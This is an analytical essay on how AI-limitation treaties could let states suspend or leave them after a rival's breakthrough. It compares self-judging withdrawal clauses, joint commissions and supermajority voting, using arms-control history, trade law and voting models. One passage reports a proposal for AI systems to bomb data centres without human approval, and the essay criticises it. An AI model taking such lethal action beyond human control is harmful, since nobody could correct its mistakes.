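The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, has a broader clause. Article X lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The text requires the party to give the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice, not six as Finke states, and to describe the events. Article XV of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, used almost the same words but required six months' notice.

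The verb "decides" leaves the judgement to the state that wants to withdraw. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, and other states can dispute whether they do, but neither treaty names anyone to settle the dispute.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and the three governments that hold the treaty's official documents questioned whether its reasons qualified as extraordinary events. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many states still do not accept that it has left. They can treat it as a violator, but nobody could annul the withdrawal. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test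 in 2006, but these did not stop its weapons programme, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, President Putin of Russia, the only other major power with a direct stake, called the decision a mistake but did not contest the American right to make it. Thirty-two members of the US House of Representatives sued President Bush for acting without Congress, and a federal court dismissed the case without ruling on whether the events behind the withdrawal were extraordinary. Bush had argued that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. He did not need to show that Russia had broken the treaty or overtaken the United States. Under an AI agreement with the same wording, a state could leave because it now wanted the systems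 that the agreement prohibited.

### The security exception in trade law

Judges have reviewed a self-judging clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, Article XXI. It allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations. For decades some governments, including the United States, argued that this phrase put the whole clause beyond review.

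A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rejected that view in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking goods on their way from Ukraine through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the exception and argued that the panel had no power to examine it. The panel divided the clause into parts:

- Whether an emergency existed was a question of fact for the panel.
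- Russia could generally define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they were genuine.
- Russia could judge whether its measures were necessary, as long as there was a plausible connection between the measures and those interests.

Russia won even though it described the emergency only vaguely, as a publicly known situation that had begun in 2014 and affected the security of its border with Ukraine. The panel found this sufficient because the conflict was so obvious. A state relying on a less obvious emergency would have had to explain its interests in more detail. Weak claims can still fail the test. In a 2020 case, another panel rejected part of Saudi Arabia's defence because the country's failure to prosecute television piracy had no plausible connection to its conflict with Qatar.

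A breakthrough exception could use this division. A panel would determine whether a rival had trained a model above an agreed limit, and the state would judge whether it needed to respond. Such a panel would have helped in 1938, when the parties had no one to establish the fact that Article 25 required. But a panel would have trouble with a secret data centre, because a state might have to reveal its intelligence sources to prove its case. Article XXI lets states withhold information they consider sensitive for their security.

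The review also took more than two and a half years from Ukraine's complaint to the ruling, and Russia's restrictions stayed in place throughout. A ruling that late on an AI declaration could damage the reputation of a state that had lied, but it could not restore the earlier restraint. Powerful states may also ignore rulings. In December 2022 panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not meet the conditions of the exception. The United States rejected the findings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges left to hear the case.

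### When a treaty is silent

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has rules for treaties with no withdrawal clause. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 54 allows withdrawal at any time if all the parties consent. Without that consent, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and in either case the state must give a year's notice. A state that wants to respond to a rival's breakthrough will therefore usually need another legal ground.

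Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides grounds for suspending an agreement if the rival is a party to it and has committed a "material" breach, which includes any violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Secretly training a model above the limit would probably qualify. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. If it has more, the others can end it by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party other than the violator may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers often cite disarmament treaties as an example of where this last rule applies, and it would probably apply to an agreement to limit AI too.

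The injured state makes the initial judgement that a breach has occurred, but Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires it to notify the other parties and normally wait three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. An AI agreement without its own suspension procedure would therefore still have a default notice period, with an exception for urgent cases.

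A state cannot use Article 60 against a rival outside the agreement, because that rival has not breached it. The state would have to rely on a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, which the International Court of Justice has interpreted narrowly. In 1997 the court ruled that Hungary could not use that article to leave an agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited new environmental knowledge, among other things, but the court did not consider such progress completely unforeseen, and it could reach the same conclusion about progress in AI.

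### Two AI drafts and their exits

Because the general rules are so restrictive, Finke's proposal and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) both include withdrawal clauses. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Both clauses use the "extraordinary events" formula, but only Finke's would let a state that withdrew join the race.

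Finke bases the recommended four months' notice on the case of the outsider's data centre, in which the signatories need enough time to stay ahead. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. That notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

The calculation leaves little margin for late discovery. If the outsider starts building on 1 January and matches the record, it opens the site on 1 May. A signatory that gives notice on 1 January is also free to respond on 1 May. One that discovers the site and gives notice on 1 March must wait until 1 July, when the outsider may be two months into a training run. Finke accepts that faster construction would undermine the estimate. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmark, since the fastest planned schedule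 for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. If the signatories could track chips reliably, they would see the danger earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

Finke supports dropping the clause where no outsider could catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation and ABM treaties. This would not bind the signatories forever, because Finke's agreement ends after five years unless they extend it for two more or approve a standing organisation's proposed conditions for relaxing it. But a state that feared being overtaken by another signatory would have no quick way out.

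MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and its Article XV requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

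Under the withdrawal clause that Scher and colleagues propose, a state decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, but leaving does not free it to compete. They wrote the clause this way because they expect that if one country left to build superintelligence, others would follow. They found no clear historical precedent for such strict conditions on withdrawal. The clause requires a year's notice so that the remaining parties have time to remove the departing state's chips, whereas Finke's four-month notice period is meant to let the departing state respond to a rival.

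A state that concluded the agreement threatened its survival probably would not comply with Article XV. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and mention stronger ones, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Their draft relies instead on the threat of force. A state that has withdrawn remains a target if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

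MIRI's proposed treaty relies on the same threat to deal with an outsider's breakthrough. Article XII permits a party to take "protective actions" against a dangerous project anywhere, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions. It must explain its action publicly and stop when the danger has passed, and an Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. A state can therefore still act on its own judgement in an emergency, but only to stop the rival, and the limits on its own AI development stay in place.

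### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take that idea further by removing the treaty. They compare relations between AI powers to nuclear deterrence and call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In their account, no state would let a rival gain overwhelming power through AI, or lose control of it, without trying to disable the project. A state could start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. A state can expect an attack on its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

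Deterrence by sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, gives each state more discretion than any of the treaties. A state need not give notice, state its reasons or consult anyone. If it sabotages a training run covertly, there may be no declaration for others to contest, because training is unpredictable enough that the damage can look like an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since covert attacks cause less diplomatic trouble. But an attacker that has misread the evidence may then never be corrected.

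Mistakes also have different consequences. A state that wrongly invokes an escalator clause releases itself and perhaps its fellow signatories from a limit, while one that wrongly sabotages a rival damages property in another country and may start a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and clearly communicated escalation steps to reduce that danger, and they think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. They expect deterrence to work without lengthy treaty negotiations, but a dependable inspection system would itself require much negotiation.

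### Whether states would sign without the right

Supporters of self-judging clauses can argue that an AI agreement would attract no important signatories without one. The argument has four premises:

1. States will not let others judge a threat to their survival.
2. Only a self-judging clause can protect them from having to do so.
3. An AI rival could advance too quickly for a state to wait for anyone else.
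4. The signatures that the clause attracts are worth more than the reliability it costs.

History supports the claim about survival as a tendency. Most of the arms control treaties that Finke surveys have "extraordinary events" clauses. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons makes leaving harder by requiring a year's notice and barring exit during an armed conflict. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, though these states object much more to being disarmed. The main counterexample is the Washington Treaty, under which five great powers limited their most important weapons for about 14 years, and an alarmed party could demand only a conference. Japan signed on those terms and gave notice that it would leave as soon as it usefully could, in December 1934. Great powers have therefore signed treaties without the right to leave on their own judgment, but those treaties covered weapons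 that took years to build.

Fear of the technology may also make states more flexible. Finke points out that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted IAEA inspections when many leaders thought nuclear war was a real possibility. Governments that feared AI as much might accept an outside judgement that they would refuse today.

A state can protect itself without being the sole judge of an emergency. The Washington Treaty eventually allowed any party to leave on two years' notice without giving a reason. The Paris Agreement on climate change allows the same after three years, with one year's notice. A fixed term, such as Finke's five years, gives similar protection. None of these exits requires anyone to decide whether a rival has broken through, so the state does not have to surrender its judgement or defend it. But they are too slow for a sudden emergency, so the argument for letting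 each state judge for itself depends heavily on the need to act quickly.

The case for speed is strongest between the leading states. The American lead over China is only about half a year, whereas Scher and colleagues think the next competitor would need a couple of years to catch up if both countries stopped. Members of an agreement that includes both would therefore have time to examine most outsiders, unless one acquired chips as quickly as Finke fears. They would need to act quickly mainly if the United States or China cheated, and Article 60 already gives the injured state a ground for suspension in that case.

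The value of a self-judging clause depends partly on which states would use it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an AI treaty only to gain an advantage and would cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to its terms. They oppose any such treaty, with or without an exit. But if they are right about China, the clause would matter most to the United States, because a state that intends to cheat secretly doesn't need to announce that it is leaving. The clause would encourage a state to sign if it means to comply but fears that others won't.

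A state's signature is worth less if the state can leave at once. In 1936 the United States and Britain accepted a clause that required them to give reasons, negotiate and wait 90 days, and they still used it when they thought they needed to. For AI, 90 days could be too long if the rival is a few months behind and already training its next model. The negotiators would have to base the waiting period on how early they expected to detect such a rival, and agree on that estimate before any of them had seen the evidence.

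## Decisions by a joint commission of the rivals

In a joint commission, the parties bound by the agreement decide together whether to suspend it, and the commission acts only when they agree. If its members are the United States and China, each can veto the other's release from the limits. The commission is permanent, unlike the conferences that the Washington Treaty of 1922 provided for, so its members already have staff and procedures when someone reports a breakthrough.

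Requiring consent makes false alarms harder to exploit, because a state that invents a threat has to convince the government that would lose most if that state were released from the agreement. But it also makes the commission more likely to miss a real emergency, especially when the suspected rival is a member.

### A commission that could only consult

Some commissions have no power to issue rulings. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission under the ABM Treaty of 1972. Each side appointed a commissioner and a deputy, and the delegations met in private at least twice a year. Under the treaty, they were to consider questions of compliance and "possible changes in the strategic situation", which would have included a technical breakthrough. They could discuss a suspected violation and agree on ways to carry out the treaty, but they could not rule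 against either government or release the other from its obligations.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one deep inland could help guide a national missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. When the Americans raised the issue in the commission, the Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

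The commission had no way to choose between the two accounts. President Reagan's administration decided on its own that the radar was a violation and told Congress so in 1985. The Soviet government did not admit the breach until 1989, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did so publicly and promised to dismantle the radar. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking better relations with the West, which probably mattered more than anything said in the commission. The six-year dispute did limited military harm because the radar never went into operation, but a secret AI project could go through several generations of models in that time.

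### Why a suspect's veto defeats the exception

Giving the commission the power to decide would not have solved the problem, because the Soviet Union would have had a vote. Suppose one member of an AI commission suspects the other of secretly training a model above the limit, and asks for a declaration that would release the accuser from the agreement. The suspect will vote no whether or not it is guilty, because a yes vote would either expose its secret project and help its rival catch up, or free its rival for no good reason. The accuser therefore gets no release and can't tell from the vote whether its suspicion was right.

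The suspect might still agree if it wanted looser limits, or if it feared that the accuser would otherwise leave the treaty. But then the outcome would depend on what each side could threaten or offer, and the evidence might matter little.

The accuser learns more by requesting an inspection. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has cheated, and expects an innocent government to admit inspectors 80% of the time and a guilty one 20% of the time. If the rival refuses, the probability of cheating rises to about 63%. These figures are invented, but governments reasoned similarly about Japan's silence in 1938. If innocent governments refused more often to protect the secrets in their data centres, the accuser would learn less from a refusal.

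Barring the suspected party from voting would remove its veto, but in a commission of two, the accuser would then decide alone. The exception would work as a self-judging clause, except that the parties would meet first. Giving anyone else a say would require more members or an outside judge.

### MIRI's Executive Council

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues creates a commission called the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the technical limits. The Council can invite other parties to take part in its debates. It can also admit more members, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the number small so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

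| Decision | Who must agree | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | Inspectors from both the United States and China | The run cannot start |
| Change the training limit in an emergency | The Director-General | The old limit stays |
| Keep an emergency change beyond 30 days | Every Council member | The change lapses |
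| Amend the treaty | Every Council member | The old text stays |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Every Council member | No inspection takes place |
| Take protective action against a suspected project | The party that acts | Other parties may act alone |

The Director-General's emergency power is the quickest way to change the rules. When inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the training limit, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. The wording does not restrict this power to tightening the rules, so a Director-General could in principle raise the training limit for 30 days because an outsider had made a breakthrough, although this would go against the treaty's purpose of preventing superintelligence. The draft also gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but does not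 make clear whether a member could use it during those 30 days.

Once the Council approves an inspection, the host state must give access within 24 hours. But approval requires consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

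The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services. The technical body must also give both of them everything it learns, unfiltered. Either government could therefore conclude that the other was cheating, but would struggle to get an official finding. Under the dispute procedure, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to the Council, where an accused member could again block a decision.

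### Who may attack a suspected project

The Council can recommend protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, but any single party with credible evidence may take them without the Council's prior approval. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling first, because the deadlines for disputes are short. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

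The acting party also has considerable control over what follows. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, or once it decides that the threat has passed. If the usual consensus rule applies to the Council's later review, a Council member could veto a finding against its own attack. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation, but a nuclear power might not keep that promise after its data centre was bombed.

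Under the draft, an inspection therefore needs the consent of both leading governments, while either one can authorize an attack alone. A government whose request for an inspection failed would lose the best peaceful way to check its suspicions but would still have the right to act on them.

### Plan A and mutual destruction of computing power

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this scenario, which describes what the group thinks governments should do, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each country would regulate its own companies, without a single global regulator, and that every participant could verify what the others were doing.

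Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two governments would verify compliance by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, tracing the existing ones and moving them to data centres that both sides could audit. The group estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be found, and that a country using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress. The two governments would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Other countries would join with little or no vote.

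Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the threat that enforces the deal as "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. A government that caught the other cheating could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres, but would expect to lose its own in return. Kokotajlo wants the new data centres to be destructible because the computing power that builds up during a pause would otherwise make a renewed race much faster.

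### The objection that Plan A has no decision procedure

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would watch and punish each other, but not how they would settle a disagreement. It quotes the scenario's account of a dispute over an AI training method, in which the American and Chinese leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to ban the method if the United States does too. Over time in the scenario, countries ban whatever a majority considers unsafe, with each country's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

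The critic argues that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are meant to do. Two governments about to put their economies at each other's mercy would want to know what steps came between a complaint and the destruction of their data centres. The critic doubts that they could easily agree on those steps, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and both might reject a casting vote by other countries.

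One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the right choice. The author invited the critic to propose something better and argued that transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the status quo even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. Muddling through might resemble the wartime coordination Kokotajlo described in the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly during the Second World War despite deep distrust, and he expects hundreds of officials in each government to do the same under Plan A.

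The comparison supports the claim that rivals can settle many practical questions without a voting rule. But the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy, whereas in a dispute over a secret breakthrough, one partner may suspect the other. The reply also doesn't address the critic's main point. A deal could be better than no deal, yet governments might still not join if they feared how its first serious dispute would end. Semafor described the plan as a little like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

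### Who decides when each side has a kill switch

Under Plan A, the United States could formally tell its companies to exceed the agreed ceiling because China had made a breakthrough. But it would still need China to keep sending the messages that let American chips run, and China would depend on the United States in the same way. Each could therefore veto the other's release from the ceiling by withholding these messages, without proving anything to a council.

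Using that veto is extremely expensive. Let *L* be a government's loss if its own data centres are destroyed, *D* the harm it would prevent by stopping a real breakthrough, and *p* the probability that the breakthrough is real. Destroying the rival's computing power is worthwhile only if *pD* exceeds *L*, or

*p* > *L* / *D*.

The government should act when the probability exceeds 25% if the harm prevented (*D*) would be four times the loss (*L*), but wait for 80% if the harm would be only a quarter larger. As an economy comes to depend more on AI, *L* grows, and unless *D* grows as fast, the government needs stronger evidence before it acts. A rival that understood this could cheat in small steps, none of which would justify so large a loss.

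Forethought thinks that a government might detect a clear violation and still not respond. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike would, under Plan A, discourage a state from enforcing the agreement. The cheating state might also copy its models elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed, and keep its lead. To stop it from rebuilding quickly, the other side would have to destroy its chip factories and robots too, which by then could make up most of its physical economy.

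The government better able to bear the loss would therefore tend to hold the decision right, but it is hard to tell which government that would be. The critic of Plan A's procedures imagines China using the switch because its economy depends less on AI chips, but Forethought's figures for 2040 suggest that China would suffer more. Each country would keep some chips in storage, where they would escape the destruction. If only those chips survived, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

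The evidence might also be unclear. The critic points out that a warning of dangerous AI might depend on experts who disagree, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy its rival's data centres quickly during a false alarm.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make the decision, bombing data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would leave the decision to the people who wrote the systems' rules, and nobody could stop the systems if they made a mistake. If Europe became a third AI power and put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could not stop a European project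 without China's help.

### What the US–China dialogue can decide

The dialogue that the United States and China set up in September 2026 cannot release either country from a limit on AI development, because there is no joint limit for it to interpret or suspend. The Standing Consultative Commission, by contrast, had a treaty to discuss. Both governments described the dialogue's purpose as to "exchange views" on the risks and benefits of AI, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement.

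Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The channel was still under development two days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

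Even a working channel would be better suited to reporting accidents than breakthroughs. A government that has lost control of a model may want to warn its rival, if only to show that the damage was not deliberate, but a government has no such reason to reveal that its secret project has succeeded.

Governments may also know too little about accidents to report them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord does not require reports to regulators either. The main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broad authority over its companies, but divides oversight among several agencies and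 has no central body that specialises in AI safety.

### Where a joint commission works better

A commission is more likely to respond to a breakthrough when the suspect is not a member. In Finke's example of an outsider building a large data centre, the United States and China could both lose their lead, so both would want to find out whether the threat was real. If both accepted the evidence, other countries would find it harder to dismiss the declaration as an excuse. The commission could then raise the limit for both members by the same amount.

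Consent is a weaker safeguard when the members' interests differ from everyone else's. If the outsider were an American ally, the United States might dispute good evidence of its progress. If both members wanted looser limits, they could exaggerate a minor advance by an outsider, and neither would have a reason to object.

Even when the suspect is a member, a commission can sometimes resolve a concern without a formal ruling. In the 1970s the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission about Soviet tests of an air-defence radar that might have had a role in missile defence, and the tests soon stopped without the Soviet Union having to admit a violation. An AI commission could ask a member to explain an unusual purchase of chips, or to suspend a doubtful training run while the two sides talked. This might prevent a false alarm, though a government determined to cheat could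 use the talks to gain time.

The commission could also settle technical questions before they led to accusations. In 1974 the Standing Consultative Commission agreed on procedures for dismantling weapons. An AI commission could agree on how to count the computing power used in training, which software to use when testing models, and what inspectors may see. These questions are easier to settle before either side knows which answer will favour it.

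When one of its own members makes the breakthrough, a commission needs a way to proceed without that member's consent. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had such a procedure, called "snapback". UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could use a veto to protect Iran.

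## Decisions by supermajority

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority of members to agree, but not all of them. A single member therefore cannot block a declaration, which it could do in a commission that works by consent, or release itself from the agreement, which it could do under a self-judging clause. The parties still have to choose how many votes to require.

### How many votes to require

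Suppose *n* members vote on whether a rival has broken through, and a declaration needs *k* votes. Each member votes yes with probability *h* (the hit rate) if the emergency is real, and with probability *f* (the false-alarm rate) if it isn't. If the members judge independently, the chance of a declaration in a real emergency is

P = Σ<sub>*j*=*k*…*n*</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *h*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>

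where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. Replacing *h* with *f* gives the chance of a declaration when there is no emergency.

The table shows this for five members who are each right 80% of the time, so *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2. The last two columns also assume that 5% of the alarms that come to a vote are real.

| Votes needed | Chance of declaring a real emergency | Chance of a false alarm when there is none | Share of declarations that are true | Best rule if a missed emergency is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
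|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% | 7% | More than 1,216 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26% | 17% | 76 to 1,216 |
| 3 | 94% | 5.8% | 46% | 4.75 to 76 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% | 85% | 0.3 to 4.75 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 98% | 0.02 to 0.3 |

Of 1,000 alarms, 50 would be real. A three-vote rule would produce about 47 true declarations and 55 false ones. Requiring a fourth vote would cut the false ones to six, but the members would miss ten more real emergencies.

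The last column comes from updating the odds after each vote. They start at 1 to 19. A yes vote multiplies them by *h*/*f*, which is 4 here, and a no vote multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*), which is a quarter. Three yes votes and two no votes therefore leave the odds at 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Four yes votes and one no vote give 64 to 19, or 77%. The members should declare if that probability exceeds their threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), which depends on how they weigh a false alarm against a missed emergency. Three yes votes are enough for a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 90% requires all five. Negotiators who disagree about how many votes to require may do so because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

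Adding members would help a great deal if they judged independently, but governments in a coalition are unlikely to do so. If 15 equally good, independent judges voted and ten votes were needed, they would declare 94% of real emergencies and raise a false alarm about once in 9,000 cases.

### When one vote is enough

In the first row of the table, any member can suspend the agreement for everyone, as each party could under Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty. With five fairly competent judges, at least one would then raise a false alarm two times out of three. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take a step that affects all of them, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it.

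In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability *e* of wrongly seeing a harmful action as good, the chance that at least one of *n* agents takes it is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

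In the model, nobody is selfish and estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so the bias comes entirely from letting the highest estimate decide. An AI agreement could therefore suffer from false alarms even if every government acted in good faith. The effect is weaker if a declaration frees only the state that makes it, but other states may soon follow.

When any one of several agents can act alone, they can protect themselves by each demanding more evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more for a case in which the true values and the errors are equally spread out. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four agents, at least one standard deviation above. A government would have to trust the others to follow the same rule, and no one could see whether they had.

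Voting needs less self-restraint. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though not that person's own mistakes. A majority vote does better because it follows the middle estimate, so one wild overestimate has little effect.

When everyone must agree, the same arithmetic works in reverse and the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council veto as an example. In the table, five honest members voting under a unanimity rule miss two-thirds of real emergencies.

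A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good. The 2013 paper concedes that the historical record is awkward for its argument, since its principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. It suggests that past societies may have been too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone helped correct this, or that humanity was lucky. The objection is weaker for breakthrough exceptions because a mistaken release, unlike a scientific claim that can be refuted, may start a race that nobody can stop. But a coalition that has spent years on an agreement may be slow to admit that the agreement is failing, and could then vote down the one member with good evidence.

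### Voters who read the same reports

If five governments all rely on the same intelligence report, they will all vote the same way, so the number of votes required makes no difference. They will declare 80% of real emergencies and raise a false alarm in 20% of other cases, just as a single member would. Only about one declaration in six will be true.

If members sometimes rely on the same report, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of an emergency than a split vote. Suppose that all five members repeat one report half the time and judge separately the other half. A four-to-one vote still means a 77% chance that the emergency is real, because the dissent shows that the members judged separately. A unanimous vote means only a 23% chance, because all five may well be repeating one report.

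*When Consensus Acquits* makes a related argument about courts whose judges may have been captured. A dissenting vote can make a conviction more believable, because an honest court and a captured one look most alike when the verdict is unanimous. The essay's example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which by tradition acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The usual mathematical models of voting don't show this effect because they treat judges as independent, so more votes to convict always mean stronger evidence of guilt.

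An AI coalition could not simply copy the Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous convictions, since its members could arrange for one of them to cast a token vote against. It could instead ask each member to state the evidence behind its vote, and count as one any votes based on the same satellite pictures or the same informant. Governments that guard their sources would resist this. Smaller members with little intelligence of their own would carry little weight in the vote, though they might still contribute an independent reading of shared evidence.

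### Why unanimity can make both errors worse

The table assumes that members vote according to their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that a rational juror may not do so under a unanimity rule. A single vote changes the result only if everyone else has voted to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can therefore reason that, if the vote matters, all the others have seen evidence of guilt and the doubt is probably mistaken, and so vote to convict. If every doubtful juror reasons this way, a vote to convict no longer shows that the juror who cast it saw evidence of guilt, as the others had assumed.

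The effect on the five-member example is large. Let *s* be the share of the time that a doubtful member votes yes anyway, and suppose that a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The members settle at the point where a doubtful member gains nothing by voting differently:

(1/19) × (1/4) × [(0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*)]<sup>4</sup> = 1/9

The first factor is the starting odds, the second is the member's own doubt, and the third is the evidence from four yes votes by the other members. The solution is *s* ≈ 0.39.

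| Rule and behaviour | Real emergencies declared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes, honest voting | 33% | 0.03% |
| Five votes, strategic voting | 52% | 3.6% |
| Four votes, strategic voting | 76% | 1.6% |

Under unanimity, strategic voting makes false alarms more than a hundred times as common. Members also vote strategically under a four-vote rule, but doubtful members then vote yes only about 6% of the time. Unanimity therefore produces both more false alarms and more missed emergencies than the four-vote rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also proved that as a jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero under every rule they studied except unanimity.

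Laboratory evidence supports the theory's account of how individuals vote better than its prediction of what groups decide. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions differed from the theory's predictions.

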